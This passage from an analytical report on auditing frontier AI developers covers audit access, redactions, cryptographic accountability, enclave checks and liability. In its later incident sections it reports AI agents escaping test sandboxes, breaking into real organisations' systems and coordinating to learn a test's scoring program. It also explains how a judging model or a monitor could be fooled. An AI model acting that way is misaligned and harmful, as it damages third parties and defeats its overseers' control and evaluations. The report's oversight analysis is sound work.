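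This rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. It also gives OpenAI advance notice of anything awkward Apollo hears. The right to report a refusal makes the rule tolerable, because a report that mentioned five refusals would worry readers even without the details.

Critics mostly objected that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that none of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded audits, that auditors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation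 is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the audit team.

The narrow scope may be a bigger weakness than the missing Slack access. As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so the auditors can't tell the public whether it does. They can still learn a lot from one large training run, and thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers all four auditors good choices.

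### Control over what auditors publish

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what auditors could publish. Its account rests on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

Anthropic answered that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that auditors it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new auditors. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that auditors can disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters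 described, and Anthropic does require its approval for reports in its lowest tier.

The terms of earlier audits in 2026 varied. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, but METR approved the final text. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the strictest terms, which applied to a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

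Redactions are hard to agree on because a trade secret can also be the evidence for a risk. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. That is a serious argument, but it would also be convenient for a company that had only commercial secrets to protect. METR could judge for itself because it had seen the sensitive data, while its readers have to trust METR.

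A short statement about redactions can help such readers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

That kind of statement doesn't cover what auditors leave out by choice. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting auditors in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. This disclosure was unusually candid, and another auditor might do the same without telling readers.

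### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

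OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside auditors.

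Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. The dispute still affects the threat model, because an employee who has read about it may say less to an auditor. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a precise rule on what staff may tell embedded auditors.

### Which safeguard answers which fear

Developers and auditors have each proposed safeguards, mostly against the other side.

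| Safeguard | Fear it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts, and laptops that stay on site | The auditor's staff copy secrets | They can still remember them |
| A ban on working at two laboratories at once | Secrets reach a rival | The same person can join the rival later |
| Private interviews | Employees say only what their employer wants | The developer may still choose who takes part |
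| Disclosure of redactions | The developer quietly removes a finding | Readers don't learn what it was |
| Separate funding | The auditor softens its report to keep its fee | The auditor still needs the developer's permission to enter |

Escorts interfere with private interviews, since few employees will criticise their company in front of a colleague. They can also learn the auditor's methods. If an auditor typed its 500 secret questions on the developer's laptop, the developer could record them, and an escort might read them off the screen. One compromise would be to escort auditors in rooms that hold sensitive systems but let them interview employees without an escort.

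If the ban on working at two laboratories covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has agreements with both. If the ban covered only individuals, METR would need separate teams that don't discuss their work with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. These would deal with the problem of auditors' later jobs, but long periods would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

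Separate funding removes only part of an auditor's dependence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. An unpaid auditor can also end up with too little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. A standard that several auditors have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary.

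Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Such a law would also have to define access, which the EU's code of practice doesn't do.

### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. Many of the contributors work for auditors, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The scale is still useful because it links each conclusion to what the auditor had to take on trust.

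| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
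| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the company, but not that it is free of serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | The company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The embedded agreements came months after the paper, so it doesn't rate them. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closest to AAL-1, since Transluce is examining selected material about one set of tests. METR's position at Anthropic is nearer to AAL-2, because its staff can look around and compare what people say with internal records. METR could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's account of its risks matches the evidence METR saw, but it couldn't rule out a hidden project with records outside the systems it can open.

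Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An embedded auditor who stays for years can notice such changes, but a team that leaves after four months has to rely on the developer to report them.

### People compared with enclaves

An enclave runs only the program that both sides approved. If the developer had loaded the incomplete Hugging Face transcripts into an enclave, it would have analysed them correctly and returned a valid attestation. METR and Redwood noticed that something was missing and asked for it. People can also follow up on an odd remark or request a document that nobody had thought to list, so they are much better suited than an enclave to looking for problems that the auditor can't describe in advance.

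People are slower, though, and can't read everything. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Auditors also remember what they saw after they leave, while an enclave destroys its keys when it shuts down. Like an egress limit, a supervised laptop protects the weights much better than it protects a small secret such as a new training method. The only sure way to stop auditors from remembering a small secret is not to show it to them. Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR for this reason, so METR cannot check it.

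The two approaches could cover some of each other's weaknesses. An embedded auditor could decide what to ask next and send its secret questions to an enclave from its own computer, without passing them through the developer's laptop. The auditor could also watch the server. AVERI's test ran on Google's machine, where an auditor with access to the data centre would have added some protection against physical attacks.

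## Proving which party broke the agreement

A joint test can end with an accusation that outsiders can't check, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals did. Suppose the auditor in the running example finds that the developer loaded a more cautious model than the one it promised. The auditor knows the developer cheated, but a regulator doesn't, because the auditor could have invented the accusation and edited its own records to match.

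*Calling out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, argues that a powerful company has little to fear from a small party that catches it cheating but can't convince anyone else. Suppose cheating would gain the developer $10 million. If only this auditor finds out, the developer loses the auditor's cooperation, worth perhaps $20 million, so cheating is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 33%. If the auditor can prove the cheating to everyone and the loss is $200 million, a 4.8% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Being able to prove cheating would therefore let the auditor run about a seventh as many checks.

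### What a fair verdict requires

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of accountability for cryptographic protocols. A judge, which can be a computer program, examines the evidence and issues a verdict on who misbehaved. Any such verdict has to meet two demands:

- It never blames an honest party.
- If somebody breaks the property that the agreement protects, such as the correctness of the score, it blames at least one guilty party.

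Either demand is easy to meet alone. A judge can avoid blaming an innocent party by never blaming anyone, or be sure to blame the guilty party by always blaming everyone.

Ideally, every guilty party would be named, but *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) shows that this is impossible under realistic assumptions. Parties can coordinate in private and make their actions depend on one another's, so the evidence may expose only some of them. The paper also distinguishes between deviating and misbehaving. For example, a developer that uploads its weights an hour late has deviated from the plan but hasn't made the score wrong.

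Sometimes the evidence points only to a group. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas to allow for this. Suppose the developer loaded the wrong weights, but the chip's report named the right ones. The verdict might be

dis(developer) ∧ (dis(host) ∨ dis(chip maker))

which means that the developer was dishonest, and so was the host or the chip maker or both. The regulator could penalise the developer on this verdict, but not the host.

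The verdict also depends on what evidence the judge is allowed to see. If question 212 is missing from the record of a run, the auditor can tell but can't convince the public without revealing the question. Graf and colleagues allow for a trusted outside judge who sees the private evidence and announces only the verdict.

All these verdicts identify parties by their signing keys. If a thief signs a false record with the developer's key, the judge will name the developer, but whether a court should do the same is a separate question.

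### When a party walks out

A party can also break the agreement by stopping. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, note that in the efficient protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority, a single party can halt the computation without anyone accusing it. They study protocols with identifiable abort, in which, if the computation aborts, all honest parties learn that it has and agree on the identity of one corrupt party.

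Suppose the developer, the auditor and a regulator each run one of three servers that hold shares of the weights and questions. Each server first commits to its inputs and to the random numbers it will use. It then sends every message to both of the others, with a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from those commitments. If the developer's server sends a message that doesn't, its proof fails, and the auditor and regulator can tell that the developer's server is at fault. In many applications the honest parties could exclude the cheater and start again, but an audit of the developer's model can't continue without the developer.

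Identifiable abort doesn't guarantee fairness. The developer could learn the score in the last round, dislike it and withhold the message the others need to read it. The others would know who had quit, but not the score. *On Sufficient Oracles for Secure Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Simkin, Siniscalchi and Yakoubov, 2021) describes identifiable abort as the strongest guarantee available when most of the parties may be dishonest.

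Ishai and colleagues assume that every message arrives before the next round begins. Real networks do not guarantee this, so it is harder to tell why a party has gone silent. If a host dropped the developer's messages, the developer would seem to have quit. The agreement should therefore give each party a second route for its messages and a deadline for using it.

### Why signing every message isn't enough

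Identifiable abort lets the participants identify which party broke the agreement, but the regulator may not be a participant. Asharov and Orlandi explain why it doesn't work to have everyone sign every message so that the auditor can show the regulator a signed record.

In the technique described earlier, the developer prepares ten encrypted copies of the computation and the auditor opens nine to check them. If the auditor asks to open a bad copy, the developer can claim that its connection failed. The auditor will be suspicious but will have no signed evidence of cheating. Even if it had such evidence, the regulator might need the auditor's decryption key to read the record, and publishing that key could reveal the questions. A dishonest auditor might also construct a false key that makes the developer's honest messages decrypt to something incriminating.

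Asharov and Orlandi solve this with signed oblivious transfer. The developer has to supply signed answers to every possible request, but the auditor receives only the answers it asked for, and the developer doesn't learn which those were. The developer therefore has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which copies the auditor will open. Each signature also covers the request, which stops the developer from giving the same harmless answer to every request.

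If a copy is bad, the auditor can turn the signed messages into a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about the auditor's questions, and nobody can forge one against an honest party. This property is called publicly verifiable covert security, and it has only slightly more overhead than a protocol that detects cheating without proving it. Baum, Orsini and colleagues combine public verifiability with identifiable abort in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*.

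### Records from a joint run

These protocols are still too slow for a large language model. A run in an enclave or on the developer's own servers needs simpler evidence:

| Record | What a judge can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that both sides signed | Which code, model and outputs they agreed on | Whether the plan was any good |
| Commitments to the weights and questions | Whether either side swapped them later | Whether they were the right ones to begin with |
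| A signed, append-only log | What the developer claims to have run, and when | Runs that it never logged |
| Repeats of randomly chosen runs | Whether the committed model produced the logged answers | Anything outside the log |

Gloria Z describes a possible log entry, which states that at a certain time a server used model M on data X and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the model and data. The developer can arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root remains. The developer signs the root and gives it to the auditor. Changing any entry changes the root, so the developer can't rewrite the log unnoticed. If the developer signs two conflicting roots for the same day, the signatures prove that it cheated.

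The tree also makes it easy to show that an entry is in the log. The developer supplies the hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the path from the entry to the root. A log of a million entries requires 20 hashes, and the other entries stay secret.

To detect unlogged runs, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. In one scheme that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets from it at random. The developer must then show that each selected packet matches a logged run. An auditor can also have a GPU do a quick calculation on the weights it's supposed to be holding. If the GPU's memory contains something else, the answer will come too late.

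### Re-running a random sample

The auditor doesn't have to repeat every run in the log. If a fraction f of the logged runs are false and it repeats k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false run is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the logged runs are false and the auditor repeats 300 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of a large log makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million runs as for a hundred thousand. If only 0.1% of the runs are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

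The formula assumes that a repeat always exposes a false run. If a repeat exposes one only half the time, 300 checks catch a false run about 78% of the time, and the auditor needs about 600 to return to 95%. The auditor must also draw the sample after the developer has signed the log, or the developer could alter the chosen entries before signing.

The first requirement for a verdict is harder to meet here. If one honest run in 1,000 fails the check by accident, an auditor that repeats 300 of an honest developer's runs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

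### When honest computers disagree

GPU rounding, which also makes repeated training steps diverge, is one cause of false alarms. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting on verifying AI development, gives another. Some models send each token to a few of many "expert" components, and that choice can vary between runs.

A small numerical difference between two machines can change a word in a model's answer. Suppose the model gives the next token a 60% chance of being "yes" and a 40% chance of being "no". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it's below 0.600. The auditor uses the same random number, but its GPU computes a 60.1% chance of "yes". The two machines disagree only if the number falls between 0.600 and 0.601, which happens for one token in 1,000. If every token were like this, a 200-token answer would still have an 18% chance of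 containing a mismatch. A rule requiring identical answers would therefore often lead to false accusations against honest developers.

Counting mismatches works much better. The auditor checks each token separately, after giving the model the text that the developer's copy had written up to that point, so one changed word doesn't cause mismatches in the rest. In this example, an honest run averages 0.2 mismatches per answer. A substitute model that put the chance of "yes" at 50% would average 20.

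*DiFR* (2025) compares the developer's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the software that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly, at no extra cost to the company running the model. A second version compares compact fingerprints of the activations and needs fewer tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains in its proofs that such comparisons work because a different model shifts the scores for possible next tokens in a consistent way, while the same model on other hardware adds only numerical noise.

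The two sides also have to use random numbers in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models. When only one token is possible, Ollama doesn't draw a random number. If the auditor's software draws one anyway, the two sides' random numbers no longer line up, and the auditor may see mismatches from then on. An honest developer would then look guilty because of a difference in sampling software. The signed plan should therefore name the sampling software as well as the model, and the auditor should repeat a failed check on other hardware before accusing anyone.

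Most of this work is recent. According to the workshop account, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with the differences between runs. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights.

### Why leaks are harder to trace

A judge can detect a false score by redoing the computation. Copying the 500 questions leaves no such evidence, because the run is still correct, every hash matches and the questions are still in place. The judge can learn from the log who had access to the questions, but not who photographed a screen. Künnemann and colleagues point out more generally that no protocol can monitor what its participants say to each other outside it.

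After a leak, investigators can often only narrow the blame to a group of suspects. If the questions appear online after a test through an API, the suspects are the auditor, the developer and anyone who broke into either. Running the test in an enclave shortens the list, because the developer never receives a readable copy of the questions. But if the chip fails and exposes them, an innocent auditor will be harder to believe, because everyone will assume it was careless.

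Re-running the model with the same random seed can catch one kind of leak, in which a program hides secrets in the model's choice of words. The program has to pick words that the seed wouldn't have produced, and these show up as mismatches. If it hid very little in each answer, the mismatches could still pass as rounding noise.

### Marked copies

A common way to trace other leaks is to make every copy slightly different. The marked items are called canaries, though they do a different job from the known-answer canaries that Godinot and colleagues use. As an illustration, suppose the auditor gives its 500 questions to the developer, to a rival developer that it also tests, and to an outside reviewer. In each copy, 490 questions are the same, and ten ask for the storage temperature of enzymes that the auditor invented. The "correct" answers differ:

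| Holder | Storage temperature of the invented enzyme Velorase |
|---|---|
| Developer | −37 °C |
| Rival developer | −41 °C |
| Reviewer | −52 °C |

If the rival's next model outputs that Velorase keeps best at −37 °C, it probably learned that from the developer's copy. One match could be a lucky guess, but five would be hard to attribute to chance. The marks also work on partial leaks. If 100 of the developer's 500 questions leak at random, there's about an 89% chance that they include at least one of the ten marked ones.

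Any two holders can compare copies, find the ten questions that differ and delete them before leaking the rest. A single holder can look up every enzyme and remove the questions about those that don't exist. Rewording the questions wouldn't hide the leaker, because the invented temperatures would remain.

Framing is a more serious problem. A reviewer who obtained the developer's copy could publish it, and the developer would take the blame. The auditor could do this even more easily because it made all the copies. A fair verdict would therefore have to be "the developer or the auditor", which adds little to what everyone already suspected.

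An enclave could reduce this problem by generating the marked questions itself and sending each holder its copy directly. It would publish a hash of the full list and reveal the list only to an agreed judge after a leak. The auditor would never see the developer's marks, so it couldn't frame the developer without stealing the developer's copy. But the marks would identify only which copy leaked, so the developer could still claim that someone had stolen it.

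### Auditor-in-a-box

Some agreements turn on questions that neither a hash nor a repeated run can answer. Suppose the developer promised not to train on the auditor's questions or on close paraphrases of them. Somebody has to compare the questions with the training data, and neither side wants to show the other its material. Auditor-in-a-box, the 2026 design mentioned earlier, gives this job to the model in its enclave:

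1. The two sides write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either ordinary code or an instruction to a named model with public weights.
2. Both sign the plan, and the enclave will run nothing else.
3. The auditor sends its questions and the developer sends its training documents, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The model checks whether any document contains or paraphrases one of the questions.
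5. A short piece of ordinary code reduces the result to "yes" or "no" and releases it.

Because the last step is fixed code, each run can release only one bit, whatever the model writes. A weekly check would release 52 bits a year. The designers have built a prototype that runs sample plans in a real enclave. One plan lets a developer search customers' chats for misuse, but only after a model has checked that the search fits a published policy.

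The signed plan and the attestation prove that this model gave this answer to this data, but not that the answer was right, so the design includes appeals. If the model wrongly says "yes", the developer has a set time to supply more context or propose another question whose answer would clear the developer. For example, the model might flag a textbook passage that resembles one of the auditor's questions, and the developer could show that the textbook is older. The enclave evaluates the appeal using prompts that both sides have signed, which prevents the auditor from using the appeal to widen the search and the developer from using it to smuggle data out.

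Letting the model flag too much seems riskier than the designers claim. They argue that it is safe because a wrong flag always leaves exonerating evidence somewhere. But the developer may have deleted the record that would clear it, and a model that misread the data could misread the appeal too. Until someone measures how often honest parties lose their appeals, a flag should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

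A dishonest developer could also abuse appeals by resubmitting small changes until one passed. The enclave therefore records every appeal and its outcome in a public, append-only ledger, with a few words describing each successful change, such as a corrected spelling. Repeated rejections would distinguish a dishonest developer from an honest one making an occasional correction. The descriptions weaken the one-bit limit, though. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, more than a year of weekly one-bit answers. Choosing from a fixed list of ten reasons would cut that to 3.3 bits.

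The enclave also can't detect whether the developer left documents out. The designers propose combining it with an embedded auditor, who would find out where the training data really is, connect the plan to that data and come back periodically to check that the connection still works.

### Rehearsing against an open model

The idea of using a model as a neutral go-between predates this prototype. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls it a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and limits on the inputs and outputs. In the millionaires' problem, for example, the output could be limited to "first" or "second". The model must retain nothing between runs, and the parties have to trust that it is good enough at the task.

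This makes it possible to compute things that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether one text paraphrases another, but the guarantee is weaker. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends on assumptions about how the model behaves, rather than on the hard mathematical problems that underlie cryptographic proofs.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version that can return more than a single word. A model's answers can reveal secrets even when it runs in an enclave, so they trained theirs not to repeat sensitive passages and added a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase them. They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who know the defence. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from tests, and a fixed "yes" or "no" is safer when that is enough.

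The main objection to all these designs is that either side can rehearse an attack. If the model's weights are public, the developer can download a copy and try thousands of phrasings until it finds one that makes the model answer "no". It can then hide that text in a training document and use it once, when it matters. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem, but they also say that running the model in an enclave effectively restricts the parties to open models, because neither party can fully check a secret one.

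Keeping the model secret would stop the rehearsals, but an auditor that supplied the model could train it to answer "yes" whenever the developer's documents mentioned a particular training method. The resulting accusation would fail on appeal, but the auditor would have learned that the documents mention the method.

The parties could instead make rehearsal less reliable by choosing the models after both sides have committed to their data. Suppose the plan names ten open models, the enclave draws three at random, and a "yes" from any of them leads to a review. If the developer's text fools four of the ten, the chance that it fools all three is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or about 3.3%. This wouldn't help against a text that fools every model, and honest developers would face more reviews because any of the three models could trigger one by mistake.

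## Dividing responsibility for risk and harm

Proving which party broke an agreement doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Sometimes two honest mistakes combine to harm a third party. People often mix up three questions that can have different answers: who caused the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, and who should pay. For example, an auditor might accidentally leave a network open, the developer might have been able to catch the mistake with a cheap automatic alert, and an insurer might be the only one with enough money to compensate the victim.

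### One harm with two causes

Suppose the auditor tests whether the developer's model can break into computers. The auditor should cut the test network off from the internet, but its isolation fails in 10% of runs. The developer should spot escapes and stop them, but its monitoring misses 20% of them. If the two failures are independent and every missed escape harms somebody, 10% × 20% = 2% of runs cause harm.

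Completely repairing either control would remove all the risk, so the auditor's fault and the developer's fault each account for the full 2 percentage points. These figures show that each party was a cause, but they can't be used to divide the costs between the parties because they add up to 200% of the harm.

The Shapley rule, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, gives shares that add up to 100%. Start with two perfect controls, introduce the faults one at a time, and record how many points each adds to the risk. Then average over the possible orders:

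| Order | Auditor's fault adds | Developer's fault adds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fault first | 0 | 2 |
| Developer's fault first | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

This calculation compares each party with a perfect one, but the contract could set a more realistic standard. If it allows the isolation to fail in 2% of runs and the monitoring to miss 20% of escapes, the parties have accepted a risk of 0.4%. The auditor is responsible for the other 1.6 percentage points, because the developer did as well as it promised.

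Even when both parties share the blame equally, it can be better for only one of them to pay for repairs. Suppose 20 of the test's 1,000 runs are expected to cause harm, and each harmful run costs third parties $100,000, for an expected total of $2 million. The auditor can halve its isolation failures for $50,000, and the developer can halve the number of escapes it misses for $600,000. Either repair alone would save $1 million. But once the auditor has made its repair, the developer's would save only another $500,000, which is less than it costs.

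So far both parties have failed by accident. Now suppose the developer benefits from missing escapes, perhaps because a recorded one would delay a release, so it ignores its monitoring. It then misses every escape, and the risk rises to 10%. The Shapley rule would assign each party 5 percentage points, holding the auditor partly responsible for the developer's choice. It is fairer to split the 2 points from accidental failures as before and assign the extra 8 to the developer, which is then responsible for 9 of the 10.

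Accident rates are therefore a reasonable guide when the parties are honest, but not when one has a motive to let a safeguard fail. In that case, the other should assume the worst. An auditor that suspects the developer of deliberately ignoring failures should plan as if the monitoring catches nothing. To keep the risk at 2%, the auditor would have to cut its isolation failure rate from 10% to 2%.

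The risk can also reach 10% without a bad motive if the two failures aren't independent. For example, if both parties believe a mistaken note that the network is closed, the developer has little reason to watch for escapes. Something similar happened in 2026.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular is a security company that tests models' hacking ability for several developers. In its tests, a model must find information hidden in a fictional company's network. During these tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got onto the internet and entered the systems of real organisations.

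Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account from a developer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access. These six runs made up three incidents. In the most serious, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published software that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

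Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic writes that both could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic had also told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, which encouraged them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise is generous, but it isn't an admission of legal liability.

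Irregular also accepted some fault, saying in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally made internet access available and, through "human oversight", had given a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. It describes the developers' disclosures as the same underlying issue rather than separate incidents. It also says that the real site lacked several common security practices. The site's owner might have been able to prevent the harm cheaply, but it had never agreed to take part in a test, so this is a poor reason to make it pay.

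Meta's spokesperson blamed the auditor, citing "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In a letter to Meta's chief executive (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026), the senator questioned whether that was the whole explanation and raised Meta's own containment, its ability to detect unusual activity in real time, and its rules for approving tests with reduced safeguards. In the illustration, all three are the developer's part of the problem.

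Google said the least about its own part. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google kept quiet because its safety measures had worked, since the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Stopping probably limited the damage, but the model had already gained access, and the companies needed to know that regardless of what it did afterwards.

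The word "misconfiguration" may make the cause sound simpler than it was. Anthropic uses it, but also describes a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the developers weren't fully aligned on how to run tests that typically had internet access. If Irregular left open a connection it had agreed to close, most of the fault is Irregular's. If there was no agreement on whether to close it, a developer that told its model the connection was closed shares the fault. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

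Irregular was the only party that could see the tests of all four developers. Anthropic alerted it on 27 July, and two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. The problem was hard to spot in any one set of logs because hacking tests are full of activity that looks suspicious. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If developers impose those deadlines, they bear some responsibility for what an auditor misses for lack of time.

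### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No outside auditor shared responsibility with OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lawfare, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities and had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk activity. It relied on its own sandbox to contain the models. OpenAI therefore controlled both the isolation and the monitoring, so it would carry both shares in the illustration. The Record calls this a genuine sandbox escape, unlike the incidents at Irregular, where the connection was already open.

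METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked. Traffic on that scale gave OpenAI many chances to notice sooner that the isolation had failed. But OpenAI took about a week to detect the attack, Financial Express reports, and Hugging Face had already announced the breach by the time OpenAI explained it.

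OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it would strengthen its controls and isolate its tests better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By saying this, OpenAI accepted that its safeguards were inadequate, but its response leaves open whether it had been careless by the standards of the time.

### The UK institute's own runs

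The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, in a test it had designed to include internet access. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved models from another developer.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI learned of it on 3 August. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI named five factors that may have contributed, including its decisions to disable some of the developers' safeguards and to allow internet access. The instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet.

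The rate was 8.2% for AISI (10 of 122 runs) and about 0.004% in Anthropic's review (6 of 141,006). Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of test, most of which probably gave the models no route to the internet, while AISI's covers one demanding challenge with an open connection, so the gap doesn't show that AISI was careless. It does suggest that an auditor who opens the connection on purpose should expect escapes and watch for them continuously. AISI had working monitoring and found the problem in days rather than months.

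| Incident | Who set up the environment | Who could see the failure | Who acted | Who accepted blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Irregular; Anthropic wrote the prompt | Both, from transcripts and logs | Anthropic found the runs, stopped its hacking tests and told Irregular and the victims | Both accepted some; Anthropic took responsibility for the fixes |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, and Meta if it monitored the run | Irregular repaired the environment; Meta disclosed the incident | Meta blamed Irregular, which acknowledged the open connection |
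| Google's model at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, and Google if it monitored the run | The model stopped; Irregular told Google, which made sure the companies knew | Irregular acknowledged issues on its side; Google pointed to its partner's changes |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face saw the attack from outside | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI traced it to its own test | OpenAI accepted that it needed better safeguards |
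| AISI's runs | AISI | AISI, from its network monitoring | AISI stopped the test and began an investigation | AISI listed faults in its own set-up |

The disclosures varied as much as the failures. The Record reports that security professionals thought several of the summer's disclosures fell short of normal practice in the technology industry. It contrasts them with AISI's technical report, which named the models, gave detection times and committed the institute to an independent review.

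### What a contract can settle

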